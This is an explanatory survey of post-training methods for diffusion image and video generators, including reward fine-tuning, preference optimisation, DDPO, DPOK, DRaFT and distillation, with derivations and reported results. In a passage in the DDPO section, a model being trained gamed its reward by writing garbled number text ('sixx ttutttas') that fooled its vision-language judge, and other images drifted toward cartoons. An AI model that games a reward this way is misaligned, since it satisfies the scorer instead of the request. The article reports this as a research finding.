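# Post-training of diffusion models: reward fine-tuning, preference optimisation and distillation for image and video generators

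## What pretraining teaches a diffusion model and what post-training changes

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image or a video by removing the noise over many steps. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate an enormous collection of captioned images or videos. Post-training then changes what the resulting base model generates or how quickly it does so.

The practice of training in two phases comes from language models, which developers first train on raw text and then tune to follow instructions. Developers later applied it to diffusion models, where there is still far less research. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives a count from January 2026 of studies on aligning either kind of model with human wishes: 93.5% concerned language models and 6.5% concerned diffusion models.

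### The noising line and the training loss

Take one training image x_0. (Large models usually work on a compressed version of it instead of pixels, which changes nothing below.) Draw ε, a block of Gaussian noise of the same size, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε

At t = 0 this is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, x_t moves along a straight line, and its velocity along that line is ε − x_0 at every point. Flow matching trains a network v_θ to predict this velocity from the noisy image, the time and the prompt c:

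L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖²

The E stands for an average over training images, noise draws and times. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, uses this form. Older diffusion models mix image and noise along a curve and often predict ε instead of the velocity, but the paper fits both kinds into one formula with different paths and different weights on t. Training never has to run the full generation process, because each example needs only one image, one draw of noise and one pass through the network.

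Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same x_t, so the network cannot determine which pair its input came from. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) showed that the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean direction of all the lines through that point. It also proved that a particle following these mean directions has, at every t, the same distribution as the noised training data. A perfectly trained model that starts from pure noise and follows these directions to t = 0 therefore produces a draw from the training distribution.

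The averaging makes the paths of the learned flow bend, because the straight training lines cross and the flow's paths cannot. Following a bent path accurately takes many short steps, each requiring another pass through a large network.

### Two kinds of sampler

A sampler is the procedure that takes those steps. An ODE sampler (for ordinary differential equation) subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity each time:

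x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

It adds no noise on the way, so the starting noise fixes the image. An SDE sampler (for stochastic differential equation) adds a little fresh noise at every step and shifts the direction to compensate. With noise of strength g(t), the equation, run backwards from t = 1, is

dx = [ v − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x) ] dt + g(t) dw

where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t and dw is the random increment. The gradient term points towards likelier noisy images. On the straight noising line it equals −(x_t + (1 − t)v)/t, so the same network supplies everything that either sampler needs.

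*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) derived the pair and showed that both equations sample from the same distribution. *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024) relates them to rectified flow, another name for the straight-line scheme. The equality holds for exact scores and infinitely small steps, which real samplers don't have. Song and colleagues took 1,000 steps with each sampler on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The ODE sampler scored 15.41 against 4.79 for an SDE sampler with one way of adding noise, but the two nearly tied with another, at 3.59 and 3.21.

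The difference also matters for post-training because reinforcement learning usually needs the probability of each action taken, and an ODE step is deterministic, so it has no useful probability. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on an image generation and editing model, identifies this as the main obstacle to applying reinforcement learning to flow matching. An SDE step is a draw from a known Gaussian, so its probability is easy to calculate.

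### Guidance, a first departure from imitation

Developers commonly sharpen the samples with classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blanked out the condition (in their case an image class, in later models a prompt) for a fraction of the examples, so that one network learned to generate both with it and without it. A tenth or a fifth of the examples worked about equally well, and half was worse. At sampling time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

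v_guided = (1 + w) · v_θ(x_t, t, c) − w · v_θ(x_t, t, no prompt)

Ho and Salimans wrote this formula for noise predictions, but it applies unchanged to velocities. At w = 0 there is no guidance. A larger w pushes each step further from what the model would have produced without the prompt. Some texts, including the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), use a scale equal to 1 + w, so the same guidance strength can appear as values that differ by one in different papers.

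On ImageNet photographs at 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans found that a little guidance improved both FID and the Inception score. FID, where lower is better, fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at a guidance weight of w = 0.3, but rose to 21.53 at w = 4. The Inception score, which is high when a classifier can easily recognise each picture, rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at w = 4. With strong guidance, individual images became clearer and more typical of their class, but the set of images became less varied and the colours became saturated.

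Guidance does not change the network's weights, so it is not post-training in the usual sense. But it already produces samples that people like better, though they are less varied and less faithful to the data.

### What the loss leaves out

The flow-matching loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual velocities. It has no term for whether the picture shows the number of objects the prompt asked for, whether a shop sign is readable, or whether anyone would want to look at the result.

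If a fifth of the training images captioned "six candles" show five or seven, then by the theorem of Liu, Gong and Liu, a model with the lowest possible loss will produce the wrong number a fifth of the time. Training longer would not help, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the data, errors included. A wrong letter on a distant sign changes only a small patch of the image, so it adds little to the squared error even if it turns the word into nonsense. The loss also gives a careful photograph and a careless snapshot the same weight if each appears once in the data. According to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), pretrained video models tend to reproduce the "average" web clip, with its motion blur and static scenes.

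The pretraining loss still matters for quality. Esser and colleagues found that models with lower validation loss tended to follow prompts better and get higher human ratings, so imitating the data more closely does make a better generator, up to a point. Better data also raises the quality a model can reach. *Lens* (2026), a report on efficient pretraining, found that long, detailed captions gave better images than the alternatives, and its corpus includes posters, slides and artificially rendered text. But if the data doesn't show something often enough, a developer can get it from pretraining only by changing the data.

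### From imitation to selection

Post-training changes the data, the objective, or both, on a much smaller scale than pretraining. It shifts the probability that the model learned to spread over a vast dataset. Lens used about 800 million images for pretraining, after filtering. For its reinforcement learning, *PromptEcho* (2026) used captions written for about 100,000 images and did not need the images once the captions existed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains two image models, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, for 150 epochs, with 48 prompts per epoch and 24 images per prompt. That comes to 1,152 images per epoch and 172,800 in total, all of which the model generated itself. These counts understate the computation, since each of those images took ten sampling steps to make before any learning could happen, but the difference in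 scale is still large.

The simplest way to change what a pretrained model generates is supervised fine-tuning. The developer keeps the flow-matching loss and continues training on a smaller set of good pictures with accurate captions, often chosen to address a known weakness. For example, the refinement stage of *LLaDA-Image* (2026) raised the share of text-heavy images and portraits to improve lettering and people. The same report found that using a large share of real images, instead of mostly synthetic ones, slowed early progress on standard benchmarks but made the final pictures much more realistic, so judging such choices early can be misleading. Some developers also fine-tune several copies of the model and average their weights, which *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) lists as a common technique called model soups.

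Fine-tuning on good examples provides no signal that a particular output is bad, and it doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. Li and colleagues describe how fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can improve a video model in that domain while making it worse at following prompts in general, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

### Turning votes into a reward

Pushing a model away from its own bad outputs requires a score, or reward, which is a number r(x, c) for a finished image x and its prompt c. A rule or an object detector can supply the reward for something like the number of candles in an image. For matters of taste, developers train a reward model on human judgements, usually collected by showing a person two images for the same prompt and having them pick one.

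The Bradley-Terry model converts votes into scores. It assumes that the chance of image x_w beating image x_l depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(x_w beats x_l) = σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 means an even split of votes, a gap of 1 means that 73% go to the higher-scoring image, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. Training minimises −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)) over the recorded votes, where x_w is the winning image and x_l the losing one. If the reward model scores the winner 2 higher than the loser, the loss on that vote is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is stronger. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* split each vote into two inputs, each pairing the prompt with one of the images, and trained the reward model on the votes in a single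 pass.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A more serious limitation is that the model gives each image a single score, which can't show how much voters disagree. If 70% of voters choose the first picture, that could reflect a mild preference everyone shares or two camps with firm, opposite tastes, but the fitted scores would be the same.

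### Reward minus a penalty for moving

With a reward in hand, a developer could simply train for the highest average score. The optimum of that goal is a model that produces a single top-scoring image for each prompt, and the top scorer may be a picture that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The standard remedy is to charge for distance from a frozen copy of the base model, the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over images drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The objective, for each prompt, is then

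J(p) = E[ r(x) ] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

with the average over images from p, and with β setting the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to find it. Put both terms under one average:

J(p) = E[ r(x) − β log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) ] = −β E[ log( p(x) / ( p_ref(x) e^(r(x)/β) ) ) ]

The product p_ref(x) e^(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all images, and define

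p_β(x) = p_ref(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the line above gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_β)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at p = p_β, so p_β maximises the objective. This reward-weighted distribution is obtained by multiplying each image's probability under the reference distribution by e^(r/β), then rescaling.

Suppose the base model can produce only three images for a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. When β = 1, the multipliers exp(reward/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. When β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and C's probability rises to 0.97.

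| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 62% |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 60% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 5% |

The exchange between reward and variety is far from even. Moving to β = 1 nearly doubles the average reward and costs almost no variety. Moving on to β = 0.25 gains another 0.62 of reward, and after that two random seeds give different pictures only about one time in twenty. If these rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model, 12% of voters would still choose A over C, yet A now appears less than once in a thousand samples. A clear majority preference has become a near-monopoly, with no flaw in the reward and no error in the optimisation. (Actual training can lose more variety than the formula predicts, a failure known as diversity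 collapse.)

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from two papers are therefore not comparable unless their rewards share a scale. The formula also multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an image that the reference model cannot produce keeps probability zero whatever its reward.

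Guidance and selection are both related to this reward-weighted distribution. Guidance is inspired by a distribution that multiplies each image's probability by a classifier's confidence to the power w. This is a reward-weighted distribution in which the reward is the log of the confidence and β is 1/w. Selection can produce p_β exactly if each image drawn from the reference model is kept with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. Supervised fine-tuning on the kept images would then aim at the same target. In the toy example with β = 0.25, about a fifth of the draws are kept, but for real prompts, where excellent images can be rare, the vast majority could be discarded.

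### Three families of methods

Nobody can compute Z for real images, since it is a sum over every possible image. The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is also hard to compute. The practical methods differ mainly in how they get around these two problems.

Reward fine-tuning generates images with the current model, scores them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Most of it is online, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just made. It can use any score, including one from a detector or a rule that has no gradient. Preference optimisation learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images, without a separate reward model. It inverts the solution above to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities relative to the reference, and Z cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both images share a prompt.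 Preference optimisation usually runs offline, on a fixed dataset, and *Mage-Flow* attributes the method's simplicity and stability to this. However, the images in the dataset may look little like what the model now produces.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs in far fewer steps, often only a few or even one, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes. A teacher that takes 50 steps with guidance needs 100 network passes per image, while a four-step student without guidance needs four. Basic distillation uses no reward, but *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Ding and Jin, 2024) groups it with reward-based fine-tuning under post-training because both start from a trained model.

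A released model may go through several of these stages. *SeFi-Image* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, few-step distillation and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Mage-Flow adds reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. Not every current product is a diffusion model. The image generator in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) is autoregressive, predicting an image as a sequence of discrete tokens much as a language model predicts text, so developers can tune it directly with language-model methods.

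## DDPO: reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gave policy-gradient training of image generators its lasting form. A policy gradient estimates, from sampled outputs and their scores, how to change a model's weights to raise the average score. Black and colleagues used their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), to train Stable Diffusion on rewards as unusual as image file size.

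A few months before DDPO, Fan and Lee (2023) applied policy gradients to small diffusion models in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*. Their reward was a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. They wanted faster sampling, and their tuned models matched or beat a 1,000-step sampler in ten steps. Black and colleagues followed the same derivation but allowed any reward.

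### Why a step is easier than an image

The probability of a finished image, which a policy gradient would need, is out of reach because countless sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture. Let t now count the sampler's steps, from pure noise x_T down to the image x_0. Then

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 … dx_T

and the integral runs over every possible intermediate image. Each factor inside it, however, is a single SDE step, a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and known spread σ_t, so

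log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

One prediction by the network gives the mean, and the rest is a squared distance.

DDPO therefore treats generation as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which an agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy, and receives rewards.

| Decision process | Denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt c, the step t and the noisy image x_t |
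| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} |
| Policy | The Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} \| x_t, c) |
| Next state | The image just chosen, with the same prompt |
| Reward | r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero before it |

The rewards along a trajectory add up to r(x_0, c), so the best policy for this process is also the model with the highest average reward.

### The gradient and the clipped update

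The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of its steps, and its logarithm is a sum. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the average reward is

∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

with the average over trajectories from the current model. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. The reward enters only as a number, so it needs no derivative.

For a Gaussian step, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t², which is the random noise that the sampler added, rescaled. The update therefore moves each predicted mean towards the sampled x_{t−1} if the image scored well, and away from it if the image scored badly.

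After a single update the old trajectories no longer come from the current model, and generating new ones is expensive. The second version of DDPO reuses them by weighting each step with an importance ratio:

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Here p_old is the model that made the images. The correction becomes unreliable as the two models drift apart, so Black and colleagues borrowed a safeguard from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With A as the advantage, each step contributes

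min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

to the quantity that training maximises. For a good image, raising a step's probability brings no further gain once ρ_t passes 1 + ε. For a bad one, lowering it brings none below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues needed an ε of only 0.0001, far below the usual range. Even if all 50 steps of a trajectory reached that limit, its probability would rise by only half a per cent.

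One training iteration goes as follows:

1. The current model generates 256 images from randomly chosen prompts, in 50 steps each, and the program stores every intermediate image and the probability of every step.
2. The reward function scores the 256 finished images.
3. The program subtracts from each reward the running average for that prompt and divides by the running standard deviation, which gives the advantage.
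4. It splits the images into four batches of 64. For each batch it recomputes the step probabilities with the latest weights, adds up the clipped gradients over all 50 steps, and updates the network.
5. It throws the images away and starts again.

A run of 50,000 images, or about 195 such iterations, took roughly four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

### What the rewards did to Stable Diffusion

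The base model was Stable Diffusion v1.4, and most prompts named an animal. One reward favoured images that make small JPEG files and another favoured large ones. Captions rarely mention file size, so prompting cannot control it. A third reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The fourth measured how well each image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, compared the description with the prompt.

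The model learned to raise each reward. When rewarded for small files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when rewarded for large ones, it added fine noise and sharp edges. When rewarded for the aesthetic score, it shifted from naturalistic pictures to drawings. On the prompt "wolf", that score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 reward evaluations, compared with 6.14 for universal guidance, which leaves the weights alone and steers sampling with the predictor's gradient. It is doubtful how well these scores measure beauty, since Black (2023) acknowledged in a footnote to *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a later account for general readers, that the aesthetic scorer had not been working correctly. The result still shows that DDPO can raise a score, but the shift to line drawings may be partly due to a bug.

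The prompts for the fourth reward combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The base model never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have given no signal. Results on it improved because the model was also learning from easier prompts. The images became cartoonish during training, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suspected that the pretraining data mostly shows such scenes as illustrations, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the drift was a mild form of reward hacking.

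The effects generalised beyond the training prompts. A model tuned for the aesthetic score on 45 animals improved about as much on 38 other animals, and somewhat less on 50 everyday objects such as toasters. Tuning for prompt agreement also worked on new activities, such as a duck taking an exam, though the evidence for this is a selection of sample images.

### The comparison with reward-weighted regression

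The main alternative at the time was reward-weighted regression (RWR). It generates images with the current model and continues training on them with the pretraining loss, giving each image a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. A simpler variant keeps only the tenth of the images with the highest rewards. In decision-process terms, RWR treats the whole image as a single action.

DDPO reached higher rewards than both variants of RWR on the two file-size tasks and the aesthetic task, for the same number of reward evaluations. DDPO's importance-sampling version did slightly better than its plain REINFORCE version. Black and colleagues attributed the gap between DDPO and RWR to RWR's weighting, which only approximately maximises reward, and its use of the pretraining loss, which only bounds the log-probability of an image. DDPO instead uses the exact probability of each denoising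 step.

The two methods also differed in how many images they collected per iteration. DDPO collected 256 and RWR collected 10,000, so DDPO learned from much fresher samples. Black and colleagues checked the effect of this by giving RWR smaller, more frequent batches, which improved its results up to a point and then worsened them, and RWR never caught up. RWR's weights are also never negative, so it can ignore a bad image but, unlike DDPO, cannot push the model away from it.

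### Six turtles in writing

DDPO has no KL penalty, and when it was rewarded for large file sizes, the images eventually became noise. According to Black, training for long enough destroyed the images on every task.

The best-known failure came from an attempt to teach counting. The prompts asked for a given number of animals, and LLaVA again served as judge. The model learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". The garbled lettering led LLaVA to accept the image as showing six turtles, which raised the reward. Such typographic attacks, in which written words override what a picture shows, were already known from other vision models, but this one arose during training without anyone designing it.

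Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent the images from deteriorating as training continued. They chose the last saved checkpoint before the deterioration began, judging by eye, so their sample images show DDPO at a favourable point in training.

### DPOK and the price of leaving the base model

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and added the missing penalty. The KL divergence between the finished images of the tuned and reference models is as intractable as the image probabilities themselves. Fan and colleagues proved that it can be no larger than a sum over steps:

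KL( p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c) ) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ]

If two samplers follow nearly the same trajectories, their final images have nearly the same distribution. Both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so each term on the right reduces to ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²), the scaled squared distance between the two predicted means. However, the penalty also applies to changes in the trajectories that leave the final images unchanged. For efficiency, Fan and colleagues dropped the part of the gradient that accounts for how one step affects the penalties at later steps.

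DPOK tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the reward model ImageReward, mostly training a separate copy for each prompt. Eight raters preferred its results to those of supervised fine-tuning on the same number of images, both for matching the prompt and for image quality. Before training, the prompt "Four roses" produced pictures of whiskey because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it produced flowers.

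The evidence for the penalty itself comes mainly from one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", where training without it gave oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues later trained a single DDPO model without a penalty on four prompts from the DPOK paper, and reported higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than DPOK's. They took DPOK's scores from that paper and used a learning rate thirty times higher, so this was not a clean test of the penalty either. On "four wolves in the park", the DDPO model's aesthetic score started to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations, which is the kind of damage a penalty is meant to limit.

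### Where the method strained

All 50 denoising steps receive the same advantage. If the first few steps lay out five wolves instead of four, the later steps are penalised equally, even if they rendered the fur perfectly. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues link this single late reward to the high variance of the gradients in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2026). Subtracting a good baseline from the reward reduces the variance. When Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final reward from each noisy image and used its prediction as the baseline, ImageReward for "A dog on the moon" rose from 0.86 to 1.51.

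Some of the noise comes from the step probabilities. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, proved that raising these probabilities is equivalent, apart from discretisation error, to pretraining with the next noisy image as the target instead of the clean one. This target has the same average but is noisier. On the straight noising line with 50 equal steps, their formulas give it a variance of about 27 per coordinate halfway through, against 4 with a clean image. When they pretrained small models on noisy targets, the models improved but took much longer to learn.

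DDPO's own baseline, a running average of rewards for each prompt, depends on seeing the same prompts repeatedly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, found that DDPO worked well on 45 prompts, raising the score from the HPSv2 preference model from 0.286 to 0.340, but failed completely with more than 100,000. They attributed the failure to the loss of per-prompt normalisation. The size of their large run supports this explanation, because it drew only 64,000 prompts in all, so a typical prompt came up less than once and had no earlier rewards to average.

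DDPO's need for random steps proved a smaller problem. It must train with an SDE sampler, which adds noise at each step, while users usually prefer a deterministic ODE sampler. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this mismatch in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. Their base model scored 0.32 on ImageReward. After DDPO training, it scored 0.92 with the SDE sampler and 0.84 with the ODE sampler, so most of the gain carried over.

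### What later methods kept

DDPO's scores from 2023 are now of historical interest, but later methods still use its decision process. The 2025 methods Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO keep the noisy image as the state, the Gaussian denoising step as the policy, the reward at the end and the clipped ratio. They replace the running average of rewards with the average reward of a group of images generated together for one prompt, so they don't need to store past rewards.

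Other methods, such as DiffusionNFT, drop the step probabilities and train on finished images with a form of the pretraining loss. This is close to RWR, except that they also train the model away from bad images. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. With the same simple policy-gradient loss, using step probabilities gave a score of 0.92, or 0.95 if the training images were generated with guidance. Estimating the probability from the finished image alone, with an ODE sampler and no guidance, gave 0.96. The scores are close, but the best recipe based on finished images was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Clipping made little difference. The approximate image probability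 to which Black and colleagues attributed RWR's weakness was therefore probably not the main cause.

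## DRaFT: sending the reward's gradient back through the sampler

DDPO uses only the value of the reward. But many rewards are computed by neural networks, so standard software can also calculate the gradient, or how the reward changes with each of the network's inputs. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which sends this gradient back through the image and the denoising steps to the model's weights.

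### The chain rule through the sampler

DRaFT maximises the average reward of finished images. With an ODE sampler, the starting noise, the prompt and the weights determine the finished image, so for a given noise and prompt, the reward is a function of the weights alone. Let t again count the sampler's steps, each of size Δ, so that x_{t−1} = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, c).

Write g_t for the gradient of the reward with respect to x_t. The calculation starts at the finished image, where g_0 = ∇r(x_0, c), and works backwards:

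g_t = g_{t−1} − Δ · (∂v_θ/∂x_t)ᵀ g_{t−1}

The first term is there because x_t feeds directly into x_{t−1}, and the second because x_t also affects the predicted velocity. (The raised T transposes the matrix of derivatives.) All the steps share one set of weights, so the gradient for the weights is a sum over steps:

∇_θ r = −Δ · Σ_t (∂v_θ(x_t, c)/∂θ)ᵀ g_{t−1}

No step needs a probability, so developers can train with the same deterministic sampler that users run.

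A score of 5.9 doesn't show which parts of an image contributed to it. DDPO has to infer this by comparing many images made with different random noise. For a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, g_0 contains 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number shows how a small change in that value would affect the score. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on a later gradient-based method, describes this as direct supervision for each sample, provided that the reward's gradients are reliable.

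### The cost in memory

Calculating these products requires the intermediate values from every layer of every network pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of memory for a single image. Fifty chained steps would therefore need about 1 TB.

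Prabhudesai and colleagues, like Clark and colleagues, used two standard techniques to reduce memory use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. In their set-up, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory. Gradient checkpointing then reduced it to 15 GB. This technique stores only a few values, such as the noisy image at the start of each sampling step, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation per training step.

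### Where each method cuts the gradient

Clark and colleagues got worse results from the full gradient than from a truncated one, even with enough memory to compute it. Their variant DRaFT-K runs the sampler as usual but sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. With K = 1, it needs no checkpointing.

DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", computes several reward gradients for that last step on each image. It adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it with the network and computes the reward gradient, then repeats this with fresh noise. Two repeats made learning about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 and added only about 10% more computation, because generating the image already took 50 steps.

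An earlier method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), truncates the gradient differently. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) introduced it along with the reward model of the same name. ReFL stops the sampler at a random point in the last ten of 40 steps and predicts the finished image directly from there. The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes back through that single prediction step only. Xu and colleagues chose late steps because ImageReward could generally distinguish good predictions from bad ones only after about 30 steps. They also kept training on real images with the pretraining loss to limit overfitting to the reward. In a human evaluation on real users' prompts, the tuned model won 59% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

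In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues draw K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. They adopted this after full backpropagation made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

Clark and colleagues compared most of these options by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2. The base model scored 0.270 on the test prompts.

| Method | Where the gradient passes | Image scored in training | HPSv2 |
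|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 steps | Finished image | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last ten steps | Finished image | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-1 | Last step | Finished image | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step, repeated with fresh noise | Finished image and re-noised copies | 0.354 |
| ReFL | One jump from a random late step | Predicted finished image | 0.343 |
| AlignProp | A random number of final steps | Finished image | Not tested |

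### Rewards and speed

The reward must be differentiable, which rules out DDPO's file-size reward in its original form. Clark and colleagues replaced it with a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. They also used an object detector as a reward to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and to add strawberries to bowls of fruit. Another run combined HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore, a second model of human preference. After that run, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the base model followed less than half the time.

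Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT improved the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. For this comparison, Black re-ran DDPO with the scoring bug fixed, and it reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 images. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs with HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that took DDPO about 23 hours. Human raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons, and its match to the prompt in 64%.

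The approach is still competitive. *FewStepRL* (2026), a study of reward fine-tuning for few-step generators, recommends using the reward gradient where it is computationally practical and calls ReFL alone a strong baseline. It had to leave out the reward for accuracy at reading rendered text, which isn't differentiable.

### Why one backward step can be enough

Each backward step multiplies the gradient by another matrix, I − Δ ∂v_θ/∂x_t. If each multiplication stretched the gradient by 10%, 49 of them would make it more than 100 times as long. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew sharply with K and were nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient for K above 30. Capping the gradient's length helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap. The one-step version performed almost identically at every cap they tried.

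A gradient from the last step can change the whole image because the same LoRA weights act at every step. To check this, Clark and colleagues started sampling with the base model and switched on the trained weights partway through. The images changed substantially only when the trained weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so training on the final step had also changed how the model behaved much earlier in sampling.

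Other experiments disagree about how well this works. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone very unstable, so ReFL picks a random step instead. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who report HPSv2 on a scale ten times larger, got 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, retrained several of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that ReFL performed far better than DRaFT-LV, the reverse of Clark and colleagues' ranking. Their learning rate was a tenth of that in Clark and colleagues' large runs, which may have hurt DRaFT-LV's results. The best place to cut off the gradient seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

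### Reaching the steps that set the layout

Early denoising steps largely settle an image's layout, and methods that train on late steps affect those early steps only indirectly. *SHORTFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient a shorter route to them. It uses Hyper-SD, a four-step student distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow the same path from noise to image. During training, the original model takes a few of the steps and the student jumps over those in between, so the gradient can reach the first steps through only a handful of network passes. Training proceeds in four stages that gradually restore the ordinary steps, and the final model samples in the usual 50.

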